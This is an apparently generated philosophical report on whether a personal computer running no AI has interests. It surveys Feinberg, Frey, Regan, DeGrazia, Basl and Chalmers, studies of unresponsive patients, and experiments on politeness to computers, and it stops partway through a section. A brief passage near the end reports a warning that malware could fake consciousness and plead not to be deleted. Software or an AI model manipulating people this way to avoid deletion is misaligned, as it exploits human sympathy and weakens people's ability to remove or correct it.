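# Does a personal computer that runs no AI have interests?

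## What it means to have an interest, and what an ordinary computer does

In moral philosophy, to have an interest in something is to stand to gain or lose by it. A child has an interest in clean drinking water, and a horse has one in shade on a hot day. Philosophers use the idea when they ask whose good people should weigh in deciding what to do, so much of the debate about animals, plants and machines is about which of them have interests. Most writers agree that humans and other mammals have interests and that stones don't, but they have long disagreed about plants.

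In this report, an *ordinary computer* is a personal computer with its operating system and usual programs, running no machine-learned model and no AI agent. Unlike animals, it has no nerves and no evolutionary kinship with anything that feels. Yet it has parts with functions, it can break down, and people routinely speak of what is good or bad for it. Most of the relevant literature comes from animal ethics, environmental ethics and the philosophy of mind, where cats, maple trees and cars are more common examples than computers.

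In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined having an interest in something as having a stake in it, which means standing to gain or lose by what happens to it. He conceded that this definition is circular, since a person would probably need some idea of an interest before knowing what counts as gaining or losing. The word "interest" has different senses depending on what counts as a gain or a loss, and whether a computer has interests depends on which sense is used.

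### Three senses of "interest"

Owners and repairers commonly say that a laptop needs more memory, that heat is bad for it, or that a new battery would do it good. They are often right, but it is less clear what these claims commit them to.

On the plainest reading, saying that a laptop needs more memory or that heat is bad for it leaves a goal unstated. The laptop needs more memory to keep many programs open without moving data back and forth to its slower disk. Heat is bad for it because a hot processor has to run more slowly and its components wear out sooner. David DeGrazia's *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022) gives similar examples: a car needs oil and petrol to run properly, a painting needs protection from vandals to stay beautiful, and the moon needs to avoid being obliterated to go on existing. Any object has needs in this sense once someone names an outcome for it, because whatever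 the outcome depends on counts as a need. In practice, people choose the outcome based on how they use the object. Joseph Moore (2023), in a critique of Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation Now* on the Practical Ethics blog, observes that he would not call a random stone damaged if he kicked it and it broke in two, though a collector who wanted it whole might. In this loose sense, anything with a use has needs, and a computer has many.

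Saying that heat is bad for the laptop itself is a different claim from saying that it causes trouble for someone with work to finish. It implies that the laptop has *a good of its own*, a condition that is good for the thing itself and not only for those who use or value it. *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness* (von Wright, 1963) distinguishes the merely useful from the beneficial. Something is typically useful because it helps towards an end that somebody pursues, and calling it useful is a purely causal judgement. Something is beneficial when it promotes the good of a being, so calling it beneficial also requires a judgement that the effect belongs to that being's good. An engineer can test the causal part of "heat is bad for the laptop" with a thermometer and failure records, but measurements of that sort cannot settle whether the laptop has a good for the heat to reduce.

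Von Wright allowed that lubrication is good for a car and that violent shocks harm a watch. But he thought that keeping a car or watch in order serves the good of its owner or user, if it serves anyone's. He regarded talk of the car's own good as metaphor, like saying that a car dislikes the local roads.

In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, Alasdair Cochrane (2009) distinguishes prudential value, which concerns how well a life goes for the individual living it, from beauty and from the value of being a fine specimen of a kind. A laptop can be beautiful and can outperform every other laptop of its model, but neither fact shows that anything is good or bad for the laptop.

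In its most demanding sense, the word "interest" implies an attitude. To *take an interest* in something is to care about it or want it, as a dog waiting at the door wants to go out. If a laptop took an interest in staying cool, it would mind overheating. People who say their computer "doesn't like" the heat usually don't mean that it cares.

### Having an interest without taking one

Having an interest in something is different from taking an interest in it. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, John Basl (2014) mentions the stock example of a smoker in a note on the debate over plants. A woman who smokes and does not want to stop takes no interest in quitting, but many people would still say that she has an interest in it, because her health would improve. She also takes a keen interest in her next cigarette, though it may do her no good.

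People who argue that plants have interests rely heavily on the distinction between having an interest and taking an interest in something. Moore argues that plants, fungi and bacteria have interests, in the sense that things can be good or bad for them, although they never consciously take an interest in anything. If having an interest never required taking one, a computer's lack of concern for anything would not be enough to show that it has no interests.

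How far the smoker example supports this depends on why quitting is good for her. Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) sorts the possible explanations into three kinds of theory. On hedonistic theories, quitting is in her interest if it would make her life happier. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is in her interest if it would best fulfil her desires over her whole life, and it might do so even if she does not want to quit, because she may very much want to see her grandchildren grow up. Only objective list theories hold that certain things, perhaps including health, are good for her whether or not she wants them.

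On the hedonistic and desire-based explanations, the smoker has an interest in quitting because she enjoys things, suffers and wants other things. Her case shows that someone can have an interest in something without wanting that very thing, but not that a thing which wants nothing can have interests, which is what the defender of plants needs to show. Basl calls the example controversial and adds that even on some objective list theories, only conscious beings can have access to the goods on the list. The example therefore doesn't support the claim that an ordinary computer has an interest in staying cool, unless the computer has some other desires or feelings on which that interest could rest.

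### Interests, welfare and moral patients

Basl defines an individual's interests as the things whose satisfaction contributes to its *welfare* and whose frustration reduces it. Welfare is how well or badly things go for an individual. A *moral patient* is an individual whose welfare people must consider for its own sake when they decide what to do. Basl distinguishes *psychological interests*, which a thing has because of its mental capacities, such as desires or attitudes, from *teleo interests* (his term), which a thing has because its parts serve ends.

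Three questions are easily confused: whether a thing has interests, whether those interests amount to a welfare, and whether anyone must take them into account. Basl's definition ties interests to welfare, so anything with an interest of either kind has a welfare. He reports, however, that some philosophers reject this for teleo interests. They hold that calling a resource good for a thing with such interests means only that it achieves some end for the thing, and that welfare does not consist of goods of this relative kind. A reader who agrees with them could accept that a computer has ends and still deny that things ever go well or badly for it.

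Whether anyone must take a thing's interests into account is a moral question, and writers can agree on the answer in practice while disagreeing about which things have interests and how much those interests count. On DeGrazia's analysis, a thing has moral status if it has interests and people have obligations about how to treat it that are based on those interests. He thinks that having interests is enough for moral status, because giving no weight to a being with interests and an experiential welfare of its own would involve a kind of bigotry. This principle covers few things, since only beings with *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, have interests in his sense. Basl assumes for the sake of argument that machines have teleo interests, but argues that the legitimate psychological interests of human beings always take precedence, so people may recycle their computers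 "with impunity".

Both philosophers would let the owner scrap an old laptop, but for different reasons. Whether scrapping it is acceptable is therefore poor evidence about whether it has interests. A judgement that a computer should be kept is also poor evidence, because the reasons may have nothing to do with its interests. It may belong to someone else, hold the only copy of a thesis, or be a scientific achievement worth keeping.

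### The ordinary computer

Basl writes, "The parts of my computer have purposes," and adds that the computer itself has a great many ends. It is easier to judge whether that gives the machine interests by looking at particular parts. Most laptops have some form of the five mechanisms below.

A laptop may have two hundred programs running, including background programs, and eight processor cores to run them on. The *scheduler*, the part of the operating system that allocates processor time, keeps a list of the programs that are ready to run. It gives one of them a core for a few thousandths of a second. When a timer goes off, the scheduler saves the program's place and gives the core to another program according to priority rules. In many schedulers, a program's priority rises the longer it waits, because a low-priority program might otherwise never run, a condition engineers call starvation.

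The timer works by sending an *interrupt*, a signal that makes the processor pause its current work and run a short routine for the device that sent it. A key press also triggers an interrupt. The processor stores its place, looks up the address of the keyboard routine in a table, runs that routine to record the key, and resumes its earlier work. This is why typed letters appear promptly even while another program is running a long calculation.

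Cooling depends on a temperature sensor in the processor. When the temperature passes a value the manufacturer chose, say 60 degrees Celsius, a controller starts the fan. It stops the fan only at a somewhat lower temperature, which keeps the fan from repeatedly switching on and off. If the temperature keeps rising, the processor slows down, and close to the limit of safe operation the computer switches off.

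The low-battery warning is similar. Circuits in the battery pack estimate the remaining charge, partly from the current that has flowed in and out. At ten per cent, or another level specified in the settings, the operating system displays a message that a programmer wrote in advance. At a lower level, many laptops copy the contents of memory to the disk and shut down.

Finally, the operating system can close programs that have stopped responding. Clicks and key presses wait in a queue until the program collects them. If it collects nothing for several seconds, the operating system marks it as unresponsive and lets the user wait or close it. Closing the program frees its memory but usually loses any unsaved work. Some operating systems also close programs without prompting the user when memory runs out.

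Each of these mechanisms acts on a measurement or signal according to a rule that engineers wrote. That description doesn't involve wanting anything, but it is just as natural to describe the mechanisms by their purpose, and say that the fan is there to keep the processor cool and that the shutdown protects the user's work. Much of the disagreement about computers concerns how much to infer from these descriptions of purpose.

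This case assumes a computer that has no learned goals and runs no agent that forms plans and carries them out. It also assumes that the computer reports nothing about its own states except readings such as temperature and charge, and that no program on it states a preference or describes a feeling. Its browser may show a conversation with a chatbot, but the language model runs on a server elsewhere and the computer only displays the text.

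Even a computer that supposedly does not learn adjusts to results on a very small scale. Its processor records which way earlier branches in a program went, uses that record to predict the next one, and revises the record when a prediction is wrong. This matters little to someone who thinks interests require feeling, but rather more to someone who ties them to learning.

Many computers now on sale would not count as ordinary in this sense, because they come with assistants that summarise documents, software that recognises speech or faces, and chips designed to run neural networks. Considering a computer that runs no AI isolates what conventional programs and hardware contribute, but conclusions about such a computer do not automatically apply to a laptop with a language model on its disk.

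### Which sense each answer relies on

DeGrazia and other writers who hold that interests require wanting or feeling deny that an ordinary computer has any, because they think only something that can care about things has interests. Those who argue that even such a computer is slightly sentient agree that interests require feeling, but they think the computer has some. Writers who start from functions ask instead whether the scheduler, the fan and other parts give the computer a good of its own, regardless of whether it can care about anything. Von Wright and others reject that proposal and grant the computer needs only in a loose sense. Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires, makes wanting relevant again, but with a much less demanding account of what it takes to want something. Writers who appeal to learning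 from reward also look for a form of wanting, in systems that change how they act according to the results.

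## Views on which interests require wanting or feeling

### Feinberg's argument from desires

Joel Feinberg's case against objects having interests began with a question in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974) about which kinds of being can have rights. He concluded that only beings with interests can. He reasoned that someone must be able to speak on behalf of a being with rights, and that a lawyer or trustee acting for a thing without interests would have nothing to defend. A being with rights must also be able to benefit from them, he argued, which requires having a good of its own.

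One of his examples was the Taj Mahal. The building would decay if people neglected it, and its custodians have a duty to maintain it. But Feinberg thought that they could hardly have a duty to help it or to avoid hurting it, since they keep it in repair for the sake of a nation's pride and the enjoyment of people who love art. His explanation has four steps:

1. Interests consist of *conations*, a word that covers desires, wishes, urges, drives, aims and similar strivings.
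2. Mere things have no conations.
3. Mere things therefore have no interests.
4. A being without interests has no good of its own, so mere things have none.

A trustee of money left to a dog differs from the custodian because the dog has appetites and simple purposes, and its welfare consists in satisfying them together.

Feinberg based the first step on the conviction that things like the Taj Mahal have no good of their own, and he suspected that this was because they lack conations. The argument is therefore more persuasive about buildings, where almost everyone shares the conviction, than about machines that regulate themselves, where some people doubt it.

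Feinberg's long list of conations includes unconscious aims, latent tendencies and "direction of growth", and a tree has a direction of growth. To exclude trees, Feinberg added that desires and aims require something like belief. An animal may want a thing because it appears to have some quality the animal is looking for, or because the animal expects it to lead to something else. A cat that runs to the kitchen at the sound of a tin expects food there. Feinberg imagined a creature that came into existence "wound up" to pursue something, without any reason for pursuing it. He thought it would have a propensity but no desire. The belief requirement fits badly with his list, since a tree's direction of growth involves no belief, yet his conclusion about trees depends on it.

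The same requirement means that, on Feinberg's account, an ordinary computer has no desires, no interests and no good of its own. Its fan controller is wound up in almost exactly Feinberg's sense. An engineer chose the temperature at which the fan starts, believing that moving air would cool the processor. The controller has no such belief, and it would still start the fan if the fan blew hot air inwards. Anyone who rejects this conclusion would have to argue that a temperature reading is already a rudimentary belief, which is more plausible on Dennett's account of belief than on Feinberg's.

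Feinberg also accepted that machines need things, but only in the loose sense in which anything with a function has needs. In a second sense, to need something is to be harmed by going without it, and only something with interests can have needs of that kind. An empty tank stops a car but does not harm it. People feel sorry for a child who needs a meal, but they reproach the owner of a car that needs washing. Similarly, when a laptop needs more memory, any sympathy goes to the person waiting for it.

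People say that machines are "doing well", as they say that plants are flourishing, and Feinberg thought such remarks usually reflected human interests. A gardener who pinches off dead flowers before they form seeds will get more flowers and say that the bush is flourishing, although she has frustrated its tendency to produce seeds. Enthusiasts who *overclock* a processor, running it faster than its rated speed, likewise say that the machine is performing superbly, even if the extra heat shortens its life. Feinberg admitted that people also speak of weeds flourishing when nobody gains by it, which he put down to irony or metaphor. He accepted talk of the interests of companies and states, but only because those interests belong to their members. A laptop has owners and users but no members, so it cannot have interests in this way.

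### The stone and the tractor

Peter Singer similarly argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that nothing can have interests unless it can suffer or enjoy things, a claim David Chalmers quotes in *Sentience and Moral Status*. Singer's example was a stone that a schoolboy kicks along a road. The stone has no interests because it cannot suffer, and nothing the boy does to it affects its welfare. A mouse, however, would have an interest in not being kicked.

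A stone cannot feel, but it also has no working parts, performs no function and cannot break down as a machine can. Someone who thinks that functions are enough for interests can therefore agree with Singer that a stone has no interests and still disagree with him about a laptop.

R. G. Frey's example of a tractor is useful because a tractor has functions and needs but no feelings. In *Interests and Rights* (1980), Frey argued against the claim that animals have interests. One way to defend that claim is to say that a dog has an interest in water because it needs water. But a tractor needs oil, because its engine will seize without it. If needing something were enough for having an interest in it, the tractor would have an interest in oil. A defender of animals who finds that absurd has to explain what, besides need, gives a dog an interest in water.

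Frey also denied that the dog wants the water. As Persson (1983) summarises the argument in a Swedish philosophy journal, Frey held that wanting requires belief, and that belief requires the ability to use language. A dog that wants someone to fill its bowl would have to believe that the bowl is empty, and Frey thought a creature without language cannot believe this. On his view, the dog therefore has no wants, and so no interests based on wants.

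In a passage of his book reproduced in *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008), Frey insisted that animals are conscious and can suffer, but he thought they lack the reflective awareness that lets people recognise experiences and actions as their own. This puts him at odds with Singer, who holds that any being that can suffer has interests.

Tom Regan argued with Frey about this at greater length than any other philosopher. *Rights, Interests and Moral Standing* (Humphreys, 2011) traces their exchange back to H. J. McCloskey's denial that animals have interests, which Feinberg was also answering. Regan criticised that denial, and Frey examined his criticism. *The Philosophy of Animal Rights* (Regan, 2025) describes animals as aware of the world and says that what happens to them matters to them. Animals feel pleasure when their needs are satisfied and pain when those needs are frustrated.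 The dog therefore differs from the tractor in a way that has nothing to do with language, since thirst is unpleasant for the dog and a dry engine is not unpleasant for the tractor.

Regan called such beings "subjects-of-a-life". Nobis (2016), in *Tom Regan on 'Kind' Arguments Against Animal Rights and For Human Rights*, says the phrase roughly means conscious and sentient beings with an experiential welfare. Regan (2011), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, denies that human and animal welfare differ in kind. He built his main argument around mentally normal mammals at least a year old, but he came to think there was abundant reason to include birds and that fish might belong too.

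Regan's position in this dispute is stronger, because Frey's requirement of language excludes too much. Frey's premises imply that a baby who cannot yet speak has no beliefs or wants, even though she cries for milk and stops when she gets it. Feinberg also thought that desire involves belief, but he required only a brute expectation, which an animal or a baby can have without words.

Both philosophers would class an ordinary computer with the tractor, so their dispute makes little difference here. The computer needs cooling as the tractor needs oil, and nothing suggests that overheating is unpleasant for it. Unlike a dog, it stores and displays sentences such as "Your battery is low". Frey held that belief requires language, but a thing can contain sentences without believing them, as a printed warning sign beside a cliff does.

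### How much feeling an interest requires

Philosophers who agree that the tractor has no interests disagree about what it would need in order to have them. DeGrazia argues that sentience is both necessary and sufficient for having interests. He reasons that anything capable of pleasant or unpleasant experiences has an interest in a good quality of life, and that anything incapable of them cannot care what happens to it. He interprets "pleasant" and "unpleasant" broadly enough to include satisfaction, frustration and every form of caring. On his account, a robot with no bodily sensations would be sentient if it was annoyed at getting a child to school late for the second time in a week.

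DeGrazia thinks present-day computers process information without feeling anything, so on his view an ordinary computer has no interests. He does not claim that machines could never feel, because he thinks nobody knows enough about how minds relate to bodies to rule it out. If a computer's information processing turned out to involve even mild discomfort, he would have to say that the computer had interests.

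*Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* separates sensation from attitude more sharply. Basl imagines an artificial mind that experiences colours but has no emotional or other response to them. Showing it a red square and then leaving it in darkness would not frustrate any interest. He then imagines a being that has the sensations people call painful but cannot dislike them. It would not care about being in that state, and the sensations would not matter even if it could remember them. Basl concludes that psychological interests require the capacity for attitudes, such as liking, disliking or wanting, though these can be as simple as a newborn baby's dislike of pain.

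Basl would therefore attribute psychological interests to an ordinary computer only if researchers found both that it was conscious and that it liked or disliked something. If a laptop had a faint experience of blue whenever its screen displayed blue, it would be conscious, but dimming the screen would not be bad for it, because, like the imagined colour mind, it would not like or dislike anything. Basl knew of no evidence that even the most advanced computers of his time, including chess computers and IBM's quiz-playing Watson, were conscious.

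Desires about the course of one's own existence are another possible basis for interests. This proposal explains why a person born unable to feel pain still has an interest in deciding what others may do to her body. It could also include a machine that formed its own goals and objected when people interfered with them. A personal computer that runs no AI has no interests on this basis, because its description excludes any program that forms its own goals. Its users and programmers chose the settings that determine when it sleeps, updates and shuts down, and it has no desire about whether to keep running.

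Chalmers denies that good or bad feeling is necessary. He asks readers to imagine "philosophical Vulcans", named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They consciously perceive, think and act, but never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They can still have projects, such as advancing science, because they judge them to be important. Chalmers thinks that killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive would be monstrous, and that killing one would be about as bad as killing a human.

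Chalmers supports this judgement by considering people whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why going from faint feelings to none should make such a large difference. If they matter only a fraction as much, then people with a narrow emotional range generally matter less than others, which he finds obviously false. A critic can reply that a creature without feelings has no desires, and so no interests. Chalmers answers that Vulcans have goals and act on them, and that neuroscientists distinguish the brain's systems for wanting from its systems for liking.

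The Vulcan example is persuasive partly because Vulcans think, plan and value things. This would satisfy Basl's requirement of attitudes, though it might not satisfy DeGrazia's requirement of sentience. The philosopher Declan Smithies describes a harder case for Chalmers, a blob on the ocean floor that has occasional experiences of brightness and nothing else. Smithies judges that the blob has no interests, because nobody can make its life go better or worse. Chalmers is unsure. He is somewhat inclined to give the blob partial moral status, because any experience may involve some meaningful contact with the world, but he accepts that this intuition is weak.

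The blob is very close to the colour mind that Basl dismisses, so the disagreement is about whether an experience can be good for a being that is indifferent to it. Smithies appeals to Peter Railton's principle that something can be valuable for a person only if that person would find it at least somewhat attractive when rational and aware. Chalmers does not accept the principle, and suggests that a sufficiently rational blob might find its experience attractive anyway. That reply seems doubtful, because a blob able to assess its experiences would be a very different creature, and its opinion would be little evidence of what is good for the one on the ocean floor. Likewise, what a laptop would want if it were rational and aware is little evidence of what is good for an actual laptop.

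To have interests based on a mental life, an ordinary computer would need attitudes on Basl's account and experiences that feel good or bad on DeGrazia's. Chalmers leans towards a more generous view, on which any experience at all might be enough for partial moral status. A writer who argues that ordinary computers are slightly sentient therefore has less to prove to Chalmers than to Basl. If the computer has no experience, all three would deny that it has interests based on a mental life. Chalmers is less certain than DeGrazia, though, that every kind of welfare requires consciousness, and he thinks it arguable that forests have a partial form of welfare.

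### Desires without consciousness

Chalmers's uncertainty comes partly from a difficulty about desire. Suppose a being's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied. People seem to have unconscious desires, and Chalmers finds it unclear why satisfying those should not count. One could reply that only a conscious being can have desires, including unconscious ones, but he notes that this depends on disputed claims about the mind. He prefers to say that consciousness is what makes it possible for anything to have value for a being, though he calls this explanation speculative.

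In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems may have welfare whether or not they are conscious. Their main examples are language agents, programs that use a large language model to store goals, form plans and act on them. They argue that such agents have beliefs and desires, and that on several leading theories of welfare this is enough for things to go well or badly for them.

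An ordinary computer runs no language agent, so the argument does not apply to it directly. But if desires can be enough for welfare without consciousness, a simpler machine that feels nothing could still have welfare if it has desires. Chalmers uses his Vulcans to describe the usual role of a desire. They have large goals and smaller goals that serve the large ones, and they act when they think an action will achieve a goal. A laptop's low-battery shutdown looks a little like this, since copying memory to the disk protects the user's work.

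The resemblance weakens when something goes wrong. A person who wanted to save her work and found the disk full would delete some old files or look for a memory stick. The computer does something similar only if a programmer foresaw a full disk and wrote a rule for it. Otherwise the copy fails and the work disappears. The programmer wrote the routine to protect the work, but the routine contains no general aim that could lead the computer to try another method.

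A desire might be nothing more than a disposition to act. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man, Radioman, who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds, but not to hear the news or music, or for any other purpose. Smithies, following Quinn, argues that Radioman has no good reason to turn on radios and does not really want to. Chalmers is inclined to say that he does want to, and that this gives him at least some reason. If a bare disposition is enough for a desire, and desires do not require consciousness, then a fan controller that reliably switches on a fan might count as wanting the fan on.

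That conclusion requires both assumptions, and neither Chalmers nor Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need accept both. Chalmers's Radioman is a conscious man, and Chalmers is inclined to think that desires matter only in conscious beings. The language agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss do far more than repeat one response. Feinberg would reject the conclusion because the controller is wound up and believes nothing. On desire-based views, the answer therefore depends on what a desire is, and engineers who knew every detail of the laptop's hardware and software could still disagree about that. DeGrazia's answer depends instead on whether the machine feels anything.

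### Interests that people do not want satisfied

People also have interests they do not want satisfied, which seems to be a problem for anyone who bases interests on wanting. The familiar example is a smoker who does not want to quit, but her interest in health may rest on other things she wants. For a harder case, Cochrane imagines a woman brought up as a slave, who believes that her life is worth less than her master's and wants above all to serve him. She can satisfy her desires, and freeing her would go against them. Cochrane thinks most people would still say that being free is in her interest.

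Cochrane rejects the idea that freedom matters only because it makes people happy or lets them get what they want. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has a pleasant life with friends and a loving wife, but they are all actors in a television programme he does not know about. Cochrane argues that Truman and the slave both lack the freedom to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. They have an interest in that freedom because they are capable of *autonomy*, which he defines as the ability to frame, revise and pursue such an idea.

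That explanation limits who can have an interest in freedom for its own sake. Cochrane argues that most animals have no such interest, because they cannot reflect on their desires and revise them. Freedom is good for them when it helps them avoid suffering or gain something else. An ordinary computer cannot revise a conception of the good either, and it has no suffering for freedom to relieve. The slave's case therefore does not support the claim that the computer has an interest in, say, choosing its own software.

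Basl compares two people, Sam and Sham, whose lives seem the same to them, but Sham's wife is secretly unfaithful and Sam's is not. Even if Sham truthfully says that he would not care about the infidelity, Basl finds it plausible that Sam has the better life, because it is more authentic. He then asks whether authenticity could be good for a being that had only sensations, and finds it unclear what an authentic life would be for it.

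Giving a machine concepts does not obviously give it interests. Basl supposes that the software in a self-driving car has a concept of a stop sign because it can reliably classify stop signs, and that engineers might give a machine a concept of authenticity in the same way. If the machine had no attitudes, he thinks it would be unnatural to say that it was worse off for treating itself as a real car when it was only a simulation. Similarly, an operating system on an ordinary computer may run inside a *virtual machine*, a program that imitates a computer, and behave as though it controlled real hardware. Nobody supposes that the operating system is worse off for this.

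Interests can also outlast every feeling and desire. Feinberg imagines that someone spreads lies about him in a remote part of the country, where hundreds of people come to despise him. He never finds out or feels hurt, but he thinks the lies have injured him, because he has an interest in his good name as well as in avoiding distress. He extends this to the dead, whose interests in their reputations and property can survive them. Even here, each interest began with a living person who cared about something. If a computer keeps backing up a novel after the novelist has died, the backups may serve a surviving interest of hers, but they do not give the computer an interest in the novel.

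In all these cases the interest belongs to someone who can want things or once could, so, like the smoker's case, they don't support the claim that the computer has interests. They also don't prove that wanting or feeling is necessary for having interests, because every example is about a human being. Someone arguing that the computer has interests would need a case in which something that has never had a desire or a feeling can still gain or lose. Trees are a more promising case than people, since acid seems bad for a maple whether or not anybody wants the maple to live.

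## What follows from a computer's inability to express preferences

Neither a maple tree nor an ordinary computer can express a preference, and it is tempting to conclude from this alone that neither has interests. For the computer, the argument runs:

1. An ordinary computer cannot express preferences.
2. Therefore it has no interests.

A computer's inability to express preferences implies that it has no interests only if a further premise links expressing preferences to having interests. Part of that link is the claim that interests depend on preferences or similar attitudes, which writers who defend the interests of plants reject. Someone who accepts that claim must still show that a computer that cannot express a preference does not have one. Expressing a preference might be part of having one, or it might be the only evidence of a preference available to anyone. A more practical suggestion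 is that an unexpressed preference can be ignored because nobody could act on it.

### Preferences without expression

If expression is part of having a preference, no being can have a preference it is unable to express. Newborn babies are a counterexample if only words count as expression, since they can dislike pain but can't speak. But a newborn who dislikes an injection cries and pulls her leg away, so this example leaves open whether a preference requires some kind of behaviour.

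Patients with severe brain injuries are a better test of that. Some do not move or speak when asked, but can follow instructions in their heads, a condition called *cognitive motor dissociation*. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* explains how researchers detect it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. They ask the patient to imagine playing tennis or visiting her home, and compare the changes in her brain with those in healthy volunteers. Other teams run similar tests at the bedside with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp.

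Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined data on 353 adults from six centres in several countries. Each patient had an fMRI test, an EEG test or both within seven days of a standard behavioural examination by trained staff, who did not know the brain test results. Of the 241 patients who showed no observable response to commands, 60 (25 per cent) responded on at least one brain test. Of the 112 who did respond observably, only 43 (38 per cent) also responded on a brain test.

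The 25 per cent figure may not apply to unresponsive patients in general, because the researchers did not draw a random sample and the rate varied between centres from 2 to 45 per cent. Just over half of the 60 patients had also shown some signs of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes. But a few genuine cases are enough to establish that a person can understand and think without being able to show it in her behaviour.

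The tests measured whether patients followed commands, not whether they preferred anything. Even so, a woman who can understand an instruction and keep imagining a game of tennis for several minutes very probably also minds being in pain. She could think before anyone scanned her, and could have done so in a hospital without a scanner, even if her brain activity during the scan counts as expression. And if any measurable internal change counts as expression, a computer may express something too, because sensors measure its internal states all the time.

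These patients could once speak, but having a preference does not seem to require ever having been able to express it. If a child were completely paralysed from birth but could feel pain, few people would operate on her without an anaesthetic. Philosophers who define a preference as a disposition to act can also accept that the patients have preferences, because an injury may prevent the action without removing the disposition. On their view, a computer would have preferences if it had such dispositions, even if it could not express them.

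### What a computer's silence shows

Doctors once had good reason to rely on expression alone as evidence of awareness. According to *Can she hear me?*, an article on patients' experience and suffering, physical movement was traditionally the only reliable sign of the mental functions involved. Brain scans now provide another. Basl lists three sources of evidence that other people have minds like one's own: shared ancestry, similar bodies and similar behaviour. The same evidence supports beliefs about animals' minds, and it is stronger for animals that are more like humans.

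Almost none of this evidence is available for an ordinary computer. Basl points out that a computer that felt pain could not report it or act as if it were in pain unless someone had enabled it to. Engineers also could not simply copy the method used with patients. Researchers can interpret a patient's scan because they have scanned healthy people who can confirm that they were imagining tennis, but no computer is known to have preferences, so engineers have nothing to compare a laptop with.

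The claim that expression is the only evidence of a preference is closer to the truth for computers than for people. But it supports only the conclusion that nobody has evidence of a computer's preferences, not that the computer has none. Basl grants that someone could say there is no evidence either way, but points out that the same would then be true of toasters and corkscrews.

The more likely a preference is to show itself, the more silence counts against it. In a study by Bodien and colleagues, for example, 69 of the 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside (62 per cent) showed no response on the brain tests. Suppose that aware patients who cannot move fail the tests just as often, and that unaware patients never pass. A doctor who gave a patient an even chance of being aware should then lower that estimate only modestly after a negative result, to 0.62 × 0.5 ÷ (0.62 × 0.5 +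 0.5), or about 38 per cent.

A laptop's failure to complain is weak evidence that it has no preferences. If a laptop somehow disliked heat, it would display no complaint unless a programmer had written one, so it is about as likely to be silent whether or not it dislikes heat. A dog with a thorn in its paw will usually limp or whine, so a dog that runs about normally probably has no thorn. Someone who doubts that a laptop has preferences needs a different reason, such as an account of desire that the laptop does not satisfy.

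### Expression without preferences

A computer can also display words that look like an expression of preference without having one. Anyone with basic programming knowledge can write a one-line program that displays "please do not switch me off". The words appear because the programmer typed them, and they would be the same whether the computer was overheating or idle. If the programmer deleted the word "not", the computer would display the opposite request, and nothing else about it would change.

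A low-battery warning depends on the state of the machine, so it is good evidence that the charge is low, but not that the computer minds. A programmer chose the wording for the user's benefit and could have used a red light instead. When a person says that she is thirsty, her remark normally depends both on her body's lack of water and on how unpleasant that is for her. The low charge corresponds to the lack of water, but nothing in the way the warning works corresponds to the unpleasantness.

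Basl makes a similar point about Siri, Apple's voice assistant. He is sure that Siri has "attitudes" of a sort, but says nobody takes them to be real because people know that programmers put them there. However, if engineers one day built a machine with real attitudes, they would have put those there too. The better reason for discounting the script's request is that we can fully explain it by an author, a line of text and a display instruction, without referring to any attitude of the computer's.

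Stone (1972) argued in *Should Trees Have Standing* that things without minds, such as rivers and forests, can "communicate their wants (needs) to us", and fairly clearly. He proposed that courts appoint guardians to bring cases on behalf of these and other natural objects. He expected critics to object that a guardian could not judge what a river needed, or that a river had "needs" only in a metaphorical sense. Stone replied that he could tell with more certainty when his lawn wanted water than the Attorney General could tell what the United States wanted.

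Stone is right that a dry lawn is easy to recognise, but his example supports only a claim about needs. He treats wants and needs as the same by putting "needs" in brackets after "wants". A fan that roars all day is just as clear a sign that a laptop needs cleaning. Williams (2025), in *The No Interest Argument and the Rights of Nature*, says that such "wants" can be classed as interests on which people can base judgements about benefit and harm. He also recognises that if being directed towards goals is enough for having interests, then cars, radiators and machine-learning algorithms may qualify, which most environmentalists would find hard to accept.

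In *On Preserving the Natural Environment*, Sagoff (1974) argued that Stone and the law professor Laurence Tribe still based policy on satisfying wants and had merely added nature's wants to those of people. Sagoff thought nobody would deny that animals' wants should count, but that it was difficult to find a procedure for determining those wants and weighing them against human ones. Engineers already have a good procedure for finding out what keeps a laptop running, but they learn only about its needs in the loose sense.

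People may also fake expressions of preference. In *Moral Status for Malware!* (2021), the computer scientist Miranda Mowbray warned that criminals might build malware (harmful software) to fake consciousness. If people hesitated to delete programs that seemed conscious, criminals would have a strong reason to write programs that display pleas not to be deleted. Developers of legitimate software usually have less to gain from this. A rule protecting any program that displayed such a plea would therefore reward the people most willing to fake one, and would make these pleas even weaker evidence of preferences than they are now.

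### Politeness to desktop computers

In the 1990s, psychologists found signs that people treated computers as if they had feelings to consider. When an interviewer asks about his own performance, people usually give kinder and more uniform answers than they would give somebody else. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people do the same with computers. In each of two studies, 30 people completed a task with a computer and then rated its performance. Some answered on that computer, some on an identical one and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave more positive and more uniform ratings. The computers communicated by text in the first study and by voice in the second.

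In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), Heyselaar repeated the text-based experiment, which Nass's group first published in 1994. The CASA ("computers are social actors") theory holds that people automatically apply to computers the social rules they use with one another. Participants read 20 facts about American culture, which they believed the computer had chosen to suit their knowledge, and took a 12-question test. Whatever they answered, the computer marked eight answers correct and displayed praise for its own teaching. Participants then rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "friendly", either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. The text on the screen never used the word "I" or suggested that the computer had emotions.

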